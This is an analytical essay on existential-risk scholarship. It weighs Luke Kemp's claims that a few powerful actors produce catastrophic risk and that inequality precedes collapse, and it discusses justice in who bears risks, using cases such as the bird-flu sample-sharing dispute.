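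Researchers can agree on how to conduct an argument without agreeing on its conclusion. In 2020, Beard and colleagues had already suggested one rule for this when they asked authors to state their confidence separately from their probabilities. Cremer and Kemp's division of the field into four subjects serves a similar purpose. The anthology also includes a "living bibliography", in which CSER researchers and colleagues use crowdsourcing and machine learning to track published work on existential and global catastrophic risk. This shared record is useful to everyone, although someone still has to decide which work is relevant.

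Futerman's lottery would apply the same idea to funding. If 40 of 100 teams meet the minimum standard and the funder can afford ten grants, each of the 40 has a one-in-four chance. An unfashionable proposal that passes is as likely to succeed as a popular one. The British Academy has awarded small research grants in a similar way since 2022. Reviewers still set the minimum, so like-minded reviewers could exclude unusual work at that stage, and the panel would need members from several schools of thought.

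For policy, the signatories rely on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same action for different reasons. Maas, who signed the Statement, had applied the idea to AI policy with Charlotte Stix in 2021. A transhumanist might want emergency food supplies for a nuclear winter because survivors could one day settle the galaxy, while somebody concerned with justice might want them because the poorest countries would starve first. They can design the programme together and correct each other's calculations.

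People cannot reach such agreements when they favour conflicting actions. The same two people could not agree on a permanent ban on human genetic enhancement, and no rule about evidence would resolve their disagreement. Researchers with shared standards could tell the public what a ban would probably prevent, what its drawbacks would be and how sure they are, but they would have no more right than anyone else to decide.

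## Justice and inequality: who causes the risk and who bears it

People who agree that the world needs emergency food supplies for a nuclear winter may still disagree about who should pay for them, and the answer may depend on who built the weapons and who would starve first. Cambridge researchers have argued that a small number of states, companies and armed forces create most catastrophic risk, that inequality makes societies more likely to collapse, and that harm and protection are distributed unequally. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a natural pandemic could kill mostly poor people even though nobody caused it, and a reckless company could endanger rich and poor equally.

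### A small number of producers

Kemp made the argument about causes in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 essay for the BBC. CSER advertised it with a line that traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power". Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, extends the claim to every catastrophic hazard that humans create. He holds people responsible both for producing a hazard and for obstructing other people's attempts to deal with it. For climate change, he gives these figures on production:

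| Who | Share |
|---|---|
| The ten countries that have emitted most | Over 75% of all emissions to date |
| Six countries and a region of 18 more | Over three-quarters of fossil-fuel reserves |
| The richest 1% of people | 15% of emissions from 1990 to 2015 |
| The richest 10% of people | 52% of emissions from 1990 to 2015 |

The figures for countries partly reflect population, since the ten most populous countries contain more than half of humanity. Comparing individuals avoids this problem. Kemp reports that the richest 1% emit more than twice as much as the poorest half of the world, so an average member of the 1% emits over 100 times as much as an average member of the poorest half.

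If the richest 1% of humanity had stopped emitting in 1990, 85% of emissions since then would still have occurred. The richest tenth accounts for about half of those emissions, but it includes many nurses and electricians in rich countries, who are not the "small, powerful band" that Kemp blames.

Kemp's evidence on obstruction is stronger, because people do not take part in obstruction by buying petrol. Fossil-fuel companies paid scientists to cast doubt on climate research, suppressed some of their own findings and set up fake community groups. From the 1980s, Exxon worked through an industry association to discredit the science and stop international climate policy. Kemp adds that the idea that "we are all to blame" was partly a strategy to shift responsibility onto consumers.

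Kemp's argument fits nuclear weapons best, since only nine states have them and the United States and Russia own almost nine-tenths of the warheads. It also fits advanced AI, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable systems. It fits other hazards badly. Kuhlemann's "unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity, come from billions of people earning a living. If a nuclear bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery, as Bostrom imagines, the danger would come from thousands of individuals. So Kemp is right about several of today's worst hazards, but overstates the case by saying "all".

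He finds the concentration hopeful because a few culprits should be easier to target than everybody. But they are also the people best able to resist, and by his own account the fossil-fuel industry has delayed climate policy for three decades. Removing one producer may not remove the hazard either. If an oil company closes a field that yields 100,000 barrels a day, and the price rises and competitors pump an extra 50,000, the closure prevents only half of the output the company was responsible for.

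Writers on AI risk use the term "multipolar trap" for a contest that pushes every competitor into harmful conduct. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp said he thinks only "Goliaths", his word for societies built on domination, fall into such traps.

### Inequality before collapse

In *Goliath's Curse*, a Goliath is a collection of hierarchies that people enforce by violence, such as master over slave and men over women. On the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp said Goliaths form more easily when rulers have resources they can see, steal and store, when a small group can monopolise weapons, and when people cannot easily leave. He said people in Papua New Guinea began farming at roughly the same time as Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which do not keep like grain, and they never formed a state.

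Kemp thinks what makes Goliaths powerful also destroys them. As wealth and power concentrate, the people at the top compete for status and care more about keeping their position than solving problems. Then a drought, invasion or rebellion brings down a society that might once have survived it. Inequality is the main cause in this account but not the only one. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature, we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) quotes Kemp listing imperial overexpansion and environmental damage alongside competition within elites and the impoverishment of everyone else.

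*Humanity's Endgame*, an article by Henry Wismayer, describes Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey about 9,000 years old, where people lived in houses of similar size for around 1,000 years. Then the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the site was empty. Wismayer reports that signs of rising inequality, such as grander houses and richer graves, came before decline in almost every case.

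Those signs are informative only if they are rarer in societies that did not collapse. Suppose inequality rose before 95 of every 100 collapses, and also in 90 of every 100 comparable periods that ended well. A historian who first thought collapse and survival equally likely should then put the chance of collapse at 51% after learning that inequality had risen. If inequality rose in only 30 of every 100 periods that ended well, the chance would be 76%. Adding more collapsed societies to a list doesn't show how often inequality rose in periods that ended well.

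The Maya city of Caracol comes closer to a fair test. Kemp reports that it went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of breakdown in the first, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. By then the city was more unequal, but it was also at war, so this comparison within a single city cannot separate the effects of inequality and war.

Kemp's largest body of evidence is a dataset of 300 states from the past 5,000 years. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Kemp and four colleagues found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose for about its first 200 years and then stayed high. Slowly growing inequality would produce this pattern, but so would exhausted soil or neighbours copying the state's weapons, and a state's lifespan does not show which of these ended it.

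Kemp is more cautious about single cases than the book's scale suggests. Asked on The Great Simplification whether human sacrifice had caused the apparent revolt at Teotihuacan, in Mexico, he said it was hard to tell from archaeological remains alone, though the leading theory was a mixture of inequality and oppression. Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), calls the book a "grand narrative" and notes that Kemp is aware that 99.99% of people from these millennia are missing from the record.

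### What specialists would accept

Some of the scholars whose work overlaps most with Kemp's have praised the book. Penguin's *Luke Kemp* page quotes Walter Scheidel saying he had always hoped someone would write it, and Penguin Australia quotes Peter Turchin, who studies political instability with large historical datasets, recommending it highly. Publishers choose such quotations, and in these neither scholar endorses Kemp's claim about inequality. Turchin's own theory is similar, since he blames crises on impoverished populations and too many people competing for elite positions. He also includes cases in which reform averted the worst outcomes, such as Britain in the 1830s and 1840s. Scheidel's argument that collapse reduces inequality does not imply that inequality causes collapse.

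Kemp's claim that collapse often helped ordinary people is more open to dispute. Wismayer cites skeletons suggesting that people at the end of the Western Roman Empire were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and that Mediterranean people grew taller again after its decline. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that living standards fell steeply, citing the disappearance of good pottery and tiled roofs from much of the west. Both may be right, since survivors with more land per person could have eaten better even as their housing got worse.

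The modern example has a similar weakness. Kemp told Wismayer that maternal mortality in Somalia dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after the government fell in 1991. Comparing the start and end of that decade leaves out the famine of 1991 and 1992, which killed some 200,000 people or more. Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be a blessing, because people now depend on a single global system and governments have nuclear weapons.

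The Soviet Union is a difficult case for the argument about wealth. Its incomes were much more equal than those of the United States, yet it built the world's largest nuclear arsenal and a vast secret biological weapons programme. Kemp can reply that power there was extremely unequal. That is a good reply, but it changes the claim from one about wealth to one about unaccountable power, which archaeologists cannot measure from the size of houses.

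Kemp proposed two remedies to Wismayer: nobody should own more than $10 million, and companies and states should pay for the damage they cause. A wealth cap would weaken billionaires who lobby against regulation, but it would not restrain a general who controls missiles. Citizens' juries address power more directly. Kemp imagines 100 randomly chosen Americans deciding in July 1945 whether to hold the first atomic test, after hearing that some physicists had worried about igniting the atmosphere. He thinks they would almost certainly have refused. That is doubtful, because 85% of Americans in a Gallup poll the following month approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. The respondents had not heard the evidence a jury would hear, but they showed little sign of reluctance that such evidence could have strengthened.

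### Who would suffer and who has protection

Kemp gives many figures for who causes ecological damage and few for who suffers it. For nuclear war, he cites an estimate that a full-scale conflict could kill more than five billion people. The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million inhabitants, so if they fought such a war, about nine in ten of the dead would be citizens of other states, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

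*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Kemp and ten colleagues, reported that about 30 million people, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, were living with average annual temperatures above 29°C. With fairly high emissions and population growth, the number could reach two billion by 2070. The paper also found that the affected areas overlap strikingly with states that are already politically fragile.

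Protection is unequal too. By the end of 2021 about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose of a Covid vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. In his 2023 chapter Kemp argues that cutting emissions would benefit poorer countries most, partly because of cleaner air. He cites an estimate that particles from burning fossil fuels caused 10.2 million deaths in 2012. Other estimates are several times lower but still very large. Even if a country gains overall, some of its poorest people can lose from the change. Kemp mentions marginalised workers in the fossil-fuel industry and indigenous communities near the mines that supply metals for clean energy.

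### Who has a say in science

Sundaram wants more people to share in governing science, starting in the laboratory. She defines governance as everything that shapes and steers a technology, including training, funding and professional codes as well as laws. Her best evidence comes from "DIY-bio", biology that people do outside universities and companies. She found that many community laboratories interview applicants, require members to work together and make them accept a code of ethics, whereas outsiders often imagine lone amateurs brewing viruses. In 2020 laboratory leaders and safety specialists published a shared biosafety handbook. These rules show that a culture of responsibility exists, but she recognises that her interviewees had a strong incentive to appear responsible.

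Sundaram also considers who can safely object. A doctoral student who worries about an experiment depends on her supervisor for equipment, money and a reference, so Sundaram wants universities to protect students who raise such questions. She also wants scientists to be wary of funding from industries that create the risks. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, gives over £8.5 million to more than 50 universities. That averages about £170,000 each, a small sum for a university but one that could pay for several students in one department.

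Nearly all the people who gain influence under these proposals are scientists. Sundaram thinks the public should put pressure on politicians and risky industries, but she describes the public's role mainly as "buy-in" and gives a laboratory's neighbours no power to refuse an experiment. The historian Charles Weiner, whom she quotes, said that the Asilomar meeting had defined gene-splicing as a technical problem with a technical solution and left out the purposes of the research. Inviting more biologists would probably not have changed that. Citizens' assemblies would go further, because their members could ask whether anyone should do the experiments at all.

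### Security in the name of humanity

Some critics find the field itself unjust, whatever its members intend. Wismayer, paraphrasing Kemp's view of Silicon Valley, compares hopes of an interplanetary civilisation to the divine mandates that ancient rulers used to justify their power. Technology fortunes have paid for much of the field. Its researchers have still spent years warning that AI companies could kill everyone, but the money may have influenced which remedies they proposed.

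Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more concerned with what governments would do with the field's ideas. Tom Hobson works at CSER and Olaf Corry at the University of Leeds. They were responding to an article with the same title by the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020), who argued that treating extinction as a national security matter could make it more likely, and proposed a security policy that protects humankind as a whole.

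Hobson and Corry object that "humanity" hides differences in who produces extreme risks and who is exposed to them. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have repeatedly excluded others from it, for example by calling them savages. Hobson and Corry also object that a risk, unlike a direct and close threat, may be distant and uncertain, so a government that takes emergency measures against every risk may never find a reason to stop. They doubt that anyone can separate security from the nation state, where officials learned to practise it, and fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite" and extend existing hierarchies.

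The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a good example of what worries them. Its preamble refers to the devastation that nuclear war would bring to "all mankind". The treaty lets five states keep their weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and forbids all other states to acquire any. Although it has probably made the world safer, it has also preserved the privilege of those five states.

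Weaker states can also appeal to humanity's common interest, though. In 2017, after a campaign about the consequences of nuclear weapons for humanity, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning them. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that the existing international order has put maintaining the nuclear order ahead of removing the danger. Hobson and Corry give good reasons to ask who is speaking for humanity, but national security elites already control the weapons, and giving up the idea of a common interest would leave them in charge.

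The powerful can also use security language to resist protective policies. *Our way of life is not up for negotiation!* (Corry and McLaren, 2023) describes how people justify extraordinary measures against climate policy by presenting it as a threat to ways of life that depend on fossil fuels. This supports Kemp's account of obstruction. A government could therefore abuse the idea of an emergency by doing too little as well as too much.

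### What longtermists can reply

Extinction would kill everyone, so a longtermist can say that justice requires preventing it. This is a good answer to the claim that catastrophes harm people unequally, and it gets stronger as the death toll rises. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could fall entirely on the poorer half, but one that killed 95% would have to kill at least 90% of the richer half too.

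The reply does not refute the claim about causes, since a company that endangers everybody equally has still wronged them. It also does not settle who should pay. If everyone alive paid an equal share of a $10 billion asteroid defence, each person would pay $1.25. That is most of a day's income for someone who lives on $2 a day, but just over 1% for someone who earns $100 a day. Equal payments would be unfair even though both people have the same interest in surviving.

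Longtermists add that future people are the least represented group, and Avin and colleagues at CSER largely agree. This strengthens the case against large emitters, some of whose victims are not yet born and will certainly have a complaint if they inherit a damaged world. It is less useful as an argument about extinction, because if humanity died out there would be no future people to have suffered an injustice. Total utilitarians still think it terrible that those people would never live, but that is a claim about lost value, not injustice.

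Longtermists can also argue that money spent on equality would reduce extinction risk less than money spent directly on the hazards. They may well be right, even if Kemp is right about inequality. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and a much more equal world would reduce it to 0.9% at a cost of $10 trillion. Suppose also that $10 billion of disease monitoring would reduce it by 0.01 percentage points. The monitoring would achieve a tenth of the reduction for a thousandth of the money, so a foundation should choose it.

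A government faces a different choice from a philanthropist. Taxing the rich to pay the poor moves money without using it up, and Kemp mainly proposes laws, which a government can pass while also paying for disease monitoring. He argues that most measures to cut emissions would pay for themselves once their health benefits are counted. The longtermist reply is therefore a weak objection to Kemp's programme, though it is good advice to philanthropists, and nobody knows how far equality would reduce the risk of extinction. Not all effective altruists oppose the programme. *The People's History of Collapse*, a post on their forum, also argues that inequality makes societies fragile and that democratic participation makes them more resilient.

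### Flu samples and flu vaccines

A dispute over bird flu samples raised most of these questions. Flu viruses change quickly, so manufacturers need recent samples to make a good vaccine. For decades countries had sent theirs to laboratories that work with the World Health Organization (WHO). By 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and it stopped sending samples. Its government had learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking permission, and it expected the doses to go to richer countries in a pandemic. This expectation proved realistic in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance.

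Everyone gained from the old arrangement, since early samples help scientists notice a dangerous strain wherever it appears. But Indonesians, who supplied the virus, had little prospect of getting the vaccine. Small farmers also bore a burden, because officials kill flocks to stop an outbreak and compensation may not cover the loss. The company had not consulted Indonesia, and nobody had consulted the farmers.

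Indonesia's critics accused it of putting the whole world at risk. They were right about the danger, so the case supports the claim that inequality raises risk. The mechanism is also much clearer than at Çatalhöyük. A government that expected no share of the protection withheld information that everybody's protection depended on. Kemp's argument about causes explains little here, because no agent of doom created the virus.

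In 2011 the WHO's member states agreed on a new framework. Manufacturers that use the system together contribute about $28 million a year. The largest have promised the WHO roughly a tenth of their vaccine in a pandemic, some free and some at affordable prices. If factories made two billion doses in the first six months, the WHO would get about 200 million, enough to give 100 million people two doses. Low-income countries have around 700 million inhabitants, so this would cover health workers and some of the most vulnerable people.

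Governments and companies negotiated the terms, and the farmers again had no direct part. But the fairer arrangement cost very little compared with other pandemic spending, and a longtermist who cared only about extinction would have good reason to pay for it. It could still fail, because it depends on governments letting doses cross borders. In 2021 India and the European Union restricted exports of Covid vaccines, and a government facing a deadlier disease would be under even more pressure to keep the vaccines its factories made.
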